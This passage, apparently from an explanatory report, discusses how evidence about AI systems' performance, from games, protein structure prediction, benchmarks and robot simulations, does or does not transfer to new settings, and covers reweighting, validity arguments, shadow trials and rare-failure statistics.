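| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games.

The learning method carried over from game to game, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the program from scratch for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. The method suited all three games because they have exact rules, no hidden information and a definite result, so a computer could generate as many practice games as it needed and score them itself.

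Mathematics can offer the same advantage. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to write formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Together with another DeepMind system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As with EMYCIN, which worked on problems structured like diagnosis, the structure of the new task mattered more than its subject.

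### From games to proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for half a century. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) explains that calculating the shape directly from physics was possible only for the simplest proteins. DeepMind therefore couldn't generate unlimited practice examples with known answers the way it had for Go.

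DeepMind's protein program, AlphaFold, learned from structures that biologists had measured over several generations. It also compared related proteins, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold 2, the successful version, did not use AlphaGo's search or self-play. In the most similar step, DeepMind used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions and measured structures.

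The team brought mainly its experience with large neural networks from Go, along with its computers and confidence. It also needed people who understood proteins. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, had spent three years at a research firm that built special computers for simulating proteins, then studied structure prediction for his doctorate.

DeepMind could test the result properly because biologists had run a contest called CASP every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet disclosed. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues helped assess the 2020 round. Their paper, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), describes CASP as doubly blind because the entrants don't know the answers and the assessors don't know who made which prediction.

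In a 2018 contest for predicting protein structures, the first AlphaFold produced the best structure for 25 of 43 test proteins, against three for the next best method. But its median error was 6.6 ångströms (a hydrogen atom is about one ångström across). Six months later DeepMind concluded that this design would never be accurate enough for biologists and started again. The new version was worse than the old one for another six months to a year. In the 2020 contest its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, and almost two thirds of its predictions were about as accurate as the best experiments. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports a larger typical error of about 1.5 ångströms over 96 targets, but also calls the accuracy unprecedented.

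CASP is a good model of fresh evidence. Its test cases came from the domain where biologists wanted to use AlphaFold, the program couldn't have memorised the answers, and people outside DeepMind judged the results. The contest also measured error in absolute terms, which showed that AlphaFold's predictions weren't yet good enough in 2018, even though it won easily. IBM had no comparable evidence when it sold Watson for cancer care. But CASP only tested predictions of protein shapes, so a biologist using AlphaFold to look for a drug still has to test whether the drug works.

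Hassabis recalls knowing as soon as AlphaGo won that the technology was ready for science. He was right about proteins, but companies seldom publicize projects that failed, so a few famous successes can't show how often capability carries over. Researchers have to examine many systems and tasks, including the failures, to find that out.

### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) mainly tested image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. It compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy after a distribution shift. The pictures included everyday objects, satellite images and wild animals. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too, and this relation was strong across different model designs, training times and amounts of training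 data.

This is good evidence that scores can help people choose between models, but it doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. Suppose three classifiers score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar pictures, and 60%, 67% and 74% on pictures from a new camera. The ranking is the same, and each extra point on the familiar pictures corresponds to 1.4 extra points on the new ones. One could therefore predict that a fourth classifier with 95% on familiar pictures would score about 81% on the new ones, but only after testing the first three on pictures from the new camera.

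The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. It can reverse when models raise their scores by relying on a clue that exists only in the familiar data. For example, if a hospital photographs most of its cancer samples with one scanner, a classifier that learns to recognise the scanner might score 95% there and 60% at another hospital, while one that ignores the scanner might score 90% and 85%. Someone choosing by the first hospital's results would pick the classifier that does worse at the second.

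In Miller and colleagues' theory, the strength of the relation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, roughly the way its features vary together. The theory implies that two shifts that look equally mild to a person can affect the ranking very differently.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A ranking can help a buyer choose a model, but it can't show which questions the model will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict this for language models by describing each question in terms of the abilities it demands as well as its subject.

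The researchers wrote 18 scales. Eleven measure demands on general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five measure the knowledge needed in different fields. Another measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and the last measures how much work the question involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

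They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

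Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

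| Questions used for testing | Average AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 4 points |

A much larger program trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but the demand ratings did better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence that performance on old tasks can predict performance on new ones. It also suggests that people should compare tasks by the abilities they demand, because labels can mislead. For example, one civil service exam is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires several other abilities.

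With an AUROC of 0.75, the study's program still ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a hospital deciding which cases to give a model. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and included the three most accurate models in the study. Zhou and colleagues think harder and more varied questions would improve the predictions. Their set had few very hard questions and few tasks in which a model has to act, see what happens and adapt. Today's models do much more of that work than the 15 they tested.

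### General-purpose models in the laboratory and the kitchen

AlphaZero's designers had to train a new program for each game, but the same general-purpose model can take on new jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary code it wrote to design small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the human body. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in the laboratory. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and only one was for the hardest target.

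GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialised model supplied the amino acid sequences and two others helped choose which designs to test. The 10.9% is therefore a result for all four models together. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the specialised design program RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper, though not with exactly the same targets. At AlphaFold's task of predicting a shape from a sequence, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialised program scored 0.93.

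An 11% success rate can still be useful because a laboratory can test the designs and discard the failures. If each design independently has a 10.9% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. For a harder target with a 2% success rate, that chance would be only about 33%. Binding is only a first step, and OpenAI hasn't shown that any of the proteins does anything useful once attached.

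A household robot can't easily discard its failures. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a benchmarking firm put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, each with a different room, lighting and layout. This was a fair test of whether its learning carried over, at least within the simulator.

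GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of the other 70. The models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The 61% is therefore a poor estimate of Astra's success rate at any particular chore. A factory could reasonably try Astra on fitting parts, starting with a real robot and watching for differences from the simulation, but these results don't justify buying it to do laundry.

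AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the protein designs all had a clear measure of success in the new domain, and many attempts could fail before anyone relied on the results. Waymo, which extended its service one area at a time, could tolerate far fewer failures and so needed much more evidence. One success shows that a system can do something, but deciding whether it is reliable enough to use requires knowing how often it fails on each kind of case it will be given, whether anyone will notice in time, and what the consequences will be.

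### Are old failures still a guide?

Past disappointments are arguably a poor guide to how well current models will carry over to new domains. MYCIN contained only medical knowledge, and Watson's engineers had to rebuild much of it for each use. A current model has a wide range of abilities, and even its makers may not know them all. In September 2026 OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for computer work, including 3D modelling. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after five iterations the model painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

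That was only a demonstration, but broader measurements support the same conclusion. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds over the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. A conclusion in August that robots would need specialised models would have been out of date by November. Assuming that a system can't do something can also cause harm, if people go without help it could have given them.

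One counterargument is that broadly capable systems still perform unevenly. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best system completes only 43% of tasks at least four times out of five. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated contest between four general models and several specialised ones. The general models were better at following instructions and judging space, but lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Noisy camera images lowered all four general models' scores. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to use the handles.

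Both arguments are right about different things. Old failure rates are weak evidence about new models, and a task that last year's model failed at is worth trying again. As models become more general, the next attempt is also more likely to succeed. The manager in the earlier example might now reasonably put the chance of success at one in three before the demonstration, instead of one in ten, and at 60% after the same demonstration. But many of the old failures happened because people treated an estimate like that as a measurement, and they can make the same mistake with a much better model.

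## How can evidence from one setting be tested for use in another?

If two settings differ only in how often each kind of case comes up, someone can calculate the new success rate without testing the system again. Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. In a demonstration where 5% of the cases are unusual, its success rate is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

In a workplace where 40% of the cases are unusual, it is

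0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%

The system hasn't changed, but it makes almost four times as many errors.

This calculation, called *reweighting*, requires a separate success rate for each kind of case and a count of the cases of each kind that the workplace gets. The overall score of 96.6% isn't enough, because a system that was right on 96.6% of each kind would have had the same score in the demonstration but wouldn't do worse in the workplace.

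An overall benchmark score can hide larger changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, across 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The overall score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. A buyer whose own work resembled the questions that got worse could not detect the decline from the overall score.

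### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this kind of calculation is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and measure its effect in each age group. They want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The *transport formula* is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

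- x is the treatment, and do(x) means that researchers assign it instead of letting people choose it.
- y is the outcome, such as recovery.
- z is an age group, and Σ means adding up over all the age groups.
- P is a probability in Los Angeles and P\* is one in New York. The upright bar means "given".

P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of recovery that the trial measured for treated people of age z, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. For an AI system, x would be using the system, y a correct result and z the kind of case. Only P\*(z) has to come from the new setting, and counting old records may be enough to find it.

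Using the formula means assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, which can't be checked from the population figures alone. Suppose the researchers had recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't change how people respond to the treatment, but they tend to vary with age, which does. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by language skills would introduce an error. To choose the right calculation, the researchers need to know why the two populations differ.

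A hospital could make the same mistake by sorting patients by the length of their notes. Suppose that in the demonstration, long notes always meant an unusual case. The hospital finds that 40% of its own patients have long notes and predicts a success rate of 86.8%. But its doctors copy a lot of text into their notes, and only 5% of its patients are unusual cases. If note length itself doesn't affect the system's performance, the true success rate is 96.6%. At a hospital whose doctors write very little, the same method would overestimate the success rate.

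Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Researchers who leave a mechanism unmarked are assuming it is the same in both, and they have to defend that assumption from what they know about the subject. If every mechanism might differ, the old result is no help. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", which is partly why the diagram is useful.

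### When reweighting fails

Reweighting gives the wrong answer if the success rates themselves change, as they did when the Air Force's targeting program received images from a new angle. If the workplace's unusual cases are harder than the demonstration's, and the system gets 50% of them right, its overall success rate will be 78.8% instead of the predicted 86.8%.

If the workplace has cases that nobody has observed, reweighting gives only a range. Suppose 60% of its cases are routine, 30% are unusual and 10% are of a new kind. The system might get none or all of the new ones right, so its success rate could be anywhere from 79.8% to 89.8%. That range may be acceptable for sorting emails, but it wouldn't be if the new cases were like the cholera patient for whom MYCIN would have recommended only an antibiotic.

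The success rates may also be poorly measured. If 5% of the cases in a 200-case demonstration are unusual, it contains only ten unusual cases. If the system gets seven of them right, its true success rate on such cases could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. Even if the rate for routine cases is exact, the predicted success rate in the workplace would then range from about 73% to 96%.

### Attaching evidence to a claim

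Two settings can differ in more than their mix of cases, and other differences call for other kinds of evidence. People who design exams have worked for decades on deciding which kinds are needed. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that they had plenty of guidance on how to collect evidence but very little on what to collect, which tempted them to collect whatever was easiest.

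Kane's remedy is to write out the *interpretive argument*, meaning all the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test score to a conclusion or decision. One then collects evidence about each, concentrating on the most doubtful. The resulting case for believing the interpretive argument is the *validity argument*.

*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide to the method, describes four inferences. For the invented tool that writes discharge notes, they might be:

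1. The marks that graders gave reflect how good the graded summaries were.
2. Those summaries show how well the tool would do on other summaries under the same test conditions.
3. Its performance in the test reflects how well it would do on the wards.
4. That performance is good enough to justify using it.

*Understanding validity and fairness issues in high-stakes individual testing situations* (Caines, Bridglall and Chatterji) explains Kane's comparison of such inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one span is missing, nobody can cross, however strong the others are. Grading 10,000 newspaper summaries instead of 100 would strengthen the second inference considerably but not the third.

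On this view, it makes no sense to call a test valid without saying what someone wants to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues also start with the claim and ask whether it is about a *criterion* or a *construct*. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook. A construct is an abstract ability, such as reasoning.

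They illustrate the difference with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is direct evidence that a model can answer questions like these, provided the benchmark covers the three subjects properly. Claiming that the model would also do well in a doctoral qualifying exam requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results. Claiming that it has general reasoning ability requires much more, including evidence that GPQA scores rise and fall with other good measures of reasoning and don't mostly reflect memory.

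A buyer can often choose a system without settling the hard question of what ability a benchmark measures, as long as the benchmark's scores reliably predict how well systems do a particular job. But somebody first has to check this by comparing several systems' scores with their performance at that job, which people rarely do.

### Checking the joins between studies

The case for using an AI product often draws on studies by different people. A developer tests the model, a vendor tests the product built on it, and a customer tests how well staff catch its mistakes. Reynolds points out that the bridge comparison takes for granted that the spans meet. He proposes an audit of the places where one study is supposed to lead to the next:

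1. Write down the claim so that observations could prove it wrong. "The tool is good at law" won't do, but "fewer than 3% of reviewed memos on termination clauses will have a serious defect" will.
2. At each join, compare the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The first study has to end where the second begins, and any mismatch needs evidence of its own.
3. If all five match, ask whether the two studies rely on compatible assumptions, and whether either has averaged over a difference that matters to the other.
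4. Carry the uncertainty forward, and check that the studies are as independent as they look. Twenty outputs from one version of a model aren't evidence about 20 systems.

Reynolds imagines a law firm with two sound studies. In one, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers who review a research tool's draft memos catch 99% of fabricated citations. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one defective memo in 1,000, but only if 10% of drafts contain an error and lawyers miss 1% of errors.

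Suppose the tool fails to find a controlling case, meaning a precedent that the court has to follow, on 20% of requests. The first study couldn't reveal this because its questions came with the texts, and the second couldn't because it counted only fabricated citations. A lawyer can't tell from the citations in a memo that another one is missing. Unless reviewers run their own search, 200 memos in every 1,000 will be defective even though the results of both studies are true.

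These figures are invented, but the error rates measured for commercial legal tools are of the same order of magnitude. In the second step of the audit, the firm would find the problem just by reading the two studies, because they examined different things and recorded different outcomes. To get the missing evidence, the firm could have lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before they see the tool's memo, then count how many the memo leaves out.

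Combining two studies can also mislead even when they match in all five parts. Suppose the firm gives the same requests to two systems, one with a high benchmark score and one with a low score. The high-scoring system's errors are mostly omitted cases, which reviewers often miss, while the low-scoring system's are mostly invented citations, which almost any reviewer will catch. Reynolds describes this situation without giving figures for the two systems, but made-up figures show how much it can matter.

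| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective drafts per 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 95% |
| Defective memos predicted from the average catch rate | 10 | 40 |
| Defective memos in fact | 30 | 20 |

Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. Someone who applied that average to both systems would choose the high-scoring one, but it leaves more defective memos. The correct calculation is

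P(final | score) = Σ P(final | draft, score) · P(draft | score)

where "draft" and "final" stand for whether the memo is defective before and after review, and the sum covers both possibilities for the draft. The review study supplies only P(final | draft). That is an adequate substitute if, for drafts that are equally defective, the system's score makes no difference to what reviewers catch. Here it makes a large difference.

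Reynolds concedes that Kane's method already has room for such checks, and that nobody has yet studied whether people who use the audit make better decisions. Filling in all the fields won't help an evaluator who knows too little about the work to think of missing cases. An evaluator could also keep narrowing a claim that has failed until some version of it passes. The audit is most useful for finding the first kind of error in the legal example, which is easy to make and takes little work to catch.

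### When a local study replaces the general claim

A firm that measures defects in its own reviewed memos doesn't need to infer their quality from a benchmark, or to know whether the model is good at law in general. But a study of one system can't show whether the benchmark predicts memo quality, because one system has only one benchmark score. To find out whether higher scores go with better memos, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests.

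Reynolds describes a hypothetical study for a group of employment lawyers in Ontario. The group takes 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer has to give. Two lawyers list the controlling cases for each request in advance. The tool then writes one memo in the ordinary way and another after someone adds irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Other lawyers review the memos, and scorers who don't know which version they are reading count the defects before and after the review.

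The firm decides beforehand what would count as success. For each row below, it wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and every citation must lead to a source.

| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
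| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected |

The rate in the second row is only 1%, but with just 200 memos the upper limit on the true rate is 3.11%, slightly above what the firm will accept. The firm could test more requests to find out whether the true rate is acceptable. Meanwhile, it can use the tool for ordinary termination-clause requests, with line-by-line review, but not for notice periods.

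The model's benchmark score is the same in every row, so the firm couldn't have used it to decide where to draw this line. The score may still help to decide which systems are worth testing. The local result applies only to that version of the tool, that review procedure and requests of that kind, so another office would have to check whether its own requests and reviewers are similar.

### Four kinds of local evidence

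Local evidence comes in four kinds, running roughly from the cheapest and weakest, a quick look at old files, to the most expensive and strongest, a large experiment. Medicine has the most developed system for collecting it, but a law firm or a factory can collect all four kinds too.

| Evidence | What people do | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past cases | Run the system on old records and compare its answers with known results | Common errors, and kinds of case it handles badly | Problems with live data, and what staff do with the answers |
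| Shadow trial | Run it on live cases and record its answers without acting on them | Changes in the cases or data, missing information, delays | Whether staff would trust it too much or ignore it |
| Supervised use | Let staff use its answers while others watch closely | Confusion, overreliance, wasted time | Whether results are better than they would have been without it |
| Controlled trial | Compare work done with and without it, preferably assigned at random | Whether it improves results | Very rare failures, and how it does at other sites or after an update |

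Past cases are easy to test on because somebody has already collected them and the results are known. But *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on assessing medical AI, warns that such tests can greatly overestimate reliability. In live use, staff are in a hurry, information is missing and the equipment varies.

A *shadow trial*, which doctors often call a silent trial, can reveal some of these problems without putting anyone at risk. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound pictures of babies' swollen kidneys to predict which babies would need surgery. On past cases its AUROC was 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020 the researchers ran it on 523 kidneys from new patients, without showing its predictions to the doctors. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it flagged every kidney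 as needing surgery.

The team first suspected the mix of patients. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But a version of the model that took age and side into account had an AUROC of only 0.51. The cause was the file format. The original pictures were JPEGs and the new ones PNGs, which gave the model slightly different input even after the same processing. When the researchers saved the new pictures as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of patients and tested it on 711 more kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91.

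Reweighting by age could not have predicted this failure, because the model had stopped working for babies of every age. Testing on more of the old pictures wouldn't have revealed it either, because they were all in the old format.

In the trial, the researchers counted a prediction of surgery as correct if surgeons eventually operated, so a model that correctly judged a child's operation unnecessary would have been marked wrong. The studies of whether Watson agreed with doctors had the same weakness. The doctors in the trial also never saw the predictions, so it couldn't show how they would use them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British study from 2026, notes that its shadow trial removed the risk of automation bias. That protected patients, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure how strong the bias would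 be.

A few months of live cases may not include the most unusual ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for deliberate stress tests, for example with scans badly distorted by metal implants, before doctors use a system. There is little agreement on how to run the rest of a shadow trial. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found no formal guidance for such trials in healthcare.

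Supervised use is the first stage at which people can affect the result. It would have exposed the problem in the experiment with medical chatbots, where the models named relevant conditions far more often on their own than when members of the public used them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of AI for choosing heart drugs, recommends checking at this stage how often doctors override the system and whether they rely on it too much. If patients do well, the system may not be the reason, because the doctors may have been unusually careful while being watched.

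Only a controlled trial can settle that, but such trials are slow and expensive. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests first running silent trials that measure something closely related to the patient's eventual health, so that researchers can drop weak systems early.

Most research stops before pilot deployment. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) counts 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past clinical data, but only six pilot deployments.

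Weaker forms of evidence are still needed when a stronger one is available. If the Toronto hospital had started with a controlled trial, it might have learned that the model didn't help without learning that the file format was the cause. Its doctors would also have been looking at useless predictions while treating babies.

### Is local evidence too slow?

Requiring local evidence everywhere can delay useful tools and duplicate work. If a hospital spends two years on a trial, the model's maker may have withdrawn the model by the time the trial ends. Meanwhile, patients go home with discharge notes containing mistakes that a tool might have prevented. And if 500 hospitals each ran the same trial, most would probably learn the same thing.

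But not every hospital needs a trial. If a hospital has good reason to believe that it differs from an already tested site only in its mix of cases, it may be enough to count its cases and reweight the earlier results. When several varied hospitals have had similar results, the next one can reasonably do less testing. A firm that can't afford the full legal study could, as Reynolds suggests, check a modest number of closed files, run a shadow trial and keep a log of mistakes. It should then limit the tool's use, perhaps to drafts that a lawyer checks line by line.

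Updates are a harder problem, since a new version can arrive every few months. But much of the work in a local study goes into choosing the cases and getting experts to agree on the right answers, and the law firm can reuse both. When the model changes, the firm can run the new version on the same 400 requests and score only the new memos. It should add some fresh requests each time, or people will gradually adjust the tool to suit the old ones. None of this works if the vendor changes the model without warning, in which case the firm has to limit its use of the tool or find another vendor.

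Releasing a system early and correcting it in use would be quicker still, but Reynolds objects that where mistakes do serious harm, this only shifts the consequences of not knowing onto the people affected. A shadow trial offers much of the same learning without those consequences, because staff carry on working as usual during the trial.

Even a very short one can be worthwhile. On the old pictures, the Toronto model had wrongly flagged 31% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. If it had still been working that well, and each kidney were an independent case, the chance of it wrongly flagging five such kidneys in a row would have been

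0.31⁵ ≈ 0.003

or about one in 350. It was flagging all of them, so a few dozen scans would have been enough to make the researchers suspicious.

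## How much testing is enough when failures are rare and serious?

The Toronto model was flagging every kidney, so a few dozen scans would have exposed its fault. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases would probably get through several thousand without a mistake. If that one failure could kill someone, people need to know how many cases without a failure would be good evidence that the system is safe.

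### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 trials without a failure is about 0.3% (3/1,000). If the true rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

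The rule-of-three shortcut works for more than about 30 trials. For a demonstration with ten successful runs, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A system that fails on average once in 15 attempts has an even chance of getting through ten without a failure. The 26% limit is too low if the company chose easy tasks or left out runs that went badly.

### 275 million miles

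In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. Showing the same for injuries or crashes would take far less driving, because they are more common.

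| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 1 month |

These are minimum figures, since real cars do crash. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show before release that the cars were safe enough. (Waymo's cars have since driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but with many versions of the software.)

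### More runs in the wrong setting

The rule of three applies only to the kind of case that people have tested. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips on dry pavements without a failure. In the town where it will work, 5% of trips are on ice, which nobody has tried. The limit for dry trips is 0.3%, but the robot could fail on every icy one, so the overall limit is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%

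After 10,000 dry trips the limit would be 5.03%, and after a million it would still be slightly above 5%. But if the company made just 100 trips on ice without a failure, the limit for icy trips would fall to 3%. Adding the two limits, each weighted by its share of trips, gives

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.4%

Assuming that the robot fails on every icy trip may be far too pessimistic. Someone who expects it to cope can use a lower failure rate if they have a reason, such as good results on ice from another robot with the same wheels and brakes. More trips on dry pavements don't justify a lower rate on ice.

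### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Some systems must be so reliable that even testing in the right setting would take too long. American rules for civil aircraft call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

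They ask what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of how reliable it is, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

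An observer with good reason to trust the program before testing can be more confident afterwards, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer decides after 1,000 failure-free hours that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

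Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults tend to show up first and the rare ones remain. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold while the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

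This doesn't rule out very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year for a long time, but the evidence came from using many copies. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini add that they never set a fixed limit on what people can show before release. The limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

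### Prior evidence

Good evidence gathered before road tests can greatly reduce the driving required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recalculated the 275 million miles for engineers who already have some confidence that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Engineers with 90% confidence need 69 million miles without a death, while those with 10% need 476 million, which is more than the original figure because the method assumes the worst about everything the engineers don't know.

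To justify the 90% confidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop, since engineers can check a simple system much more thoroughly than one based on machine learning. They would also want to know how often similar systems, checked in the same way, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A successful demonstration in another setting is a poor basis for such high confidence, because the engineers would have to assume the similarity they were trying to establish.

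A medical example shows how much the starting belief can matter. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray dye that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye. Winkler and colleagues start from a belief based on the old dye's record and get 0.11%, which would make the new dye safer than the old.

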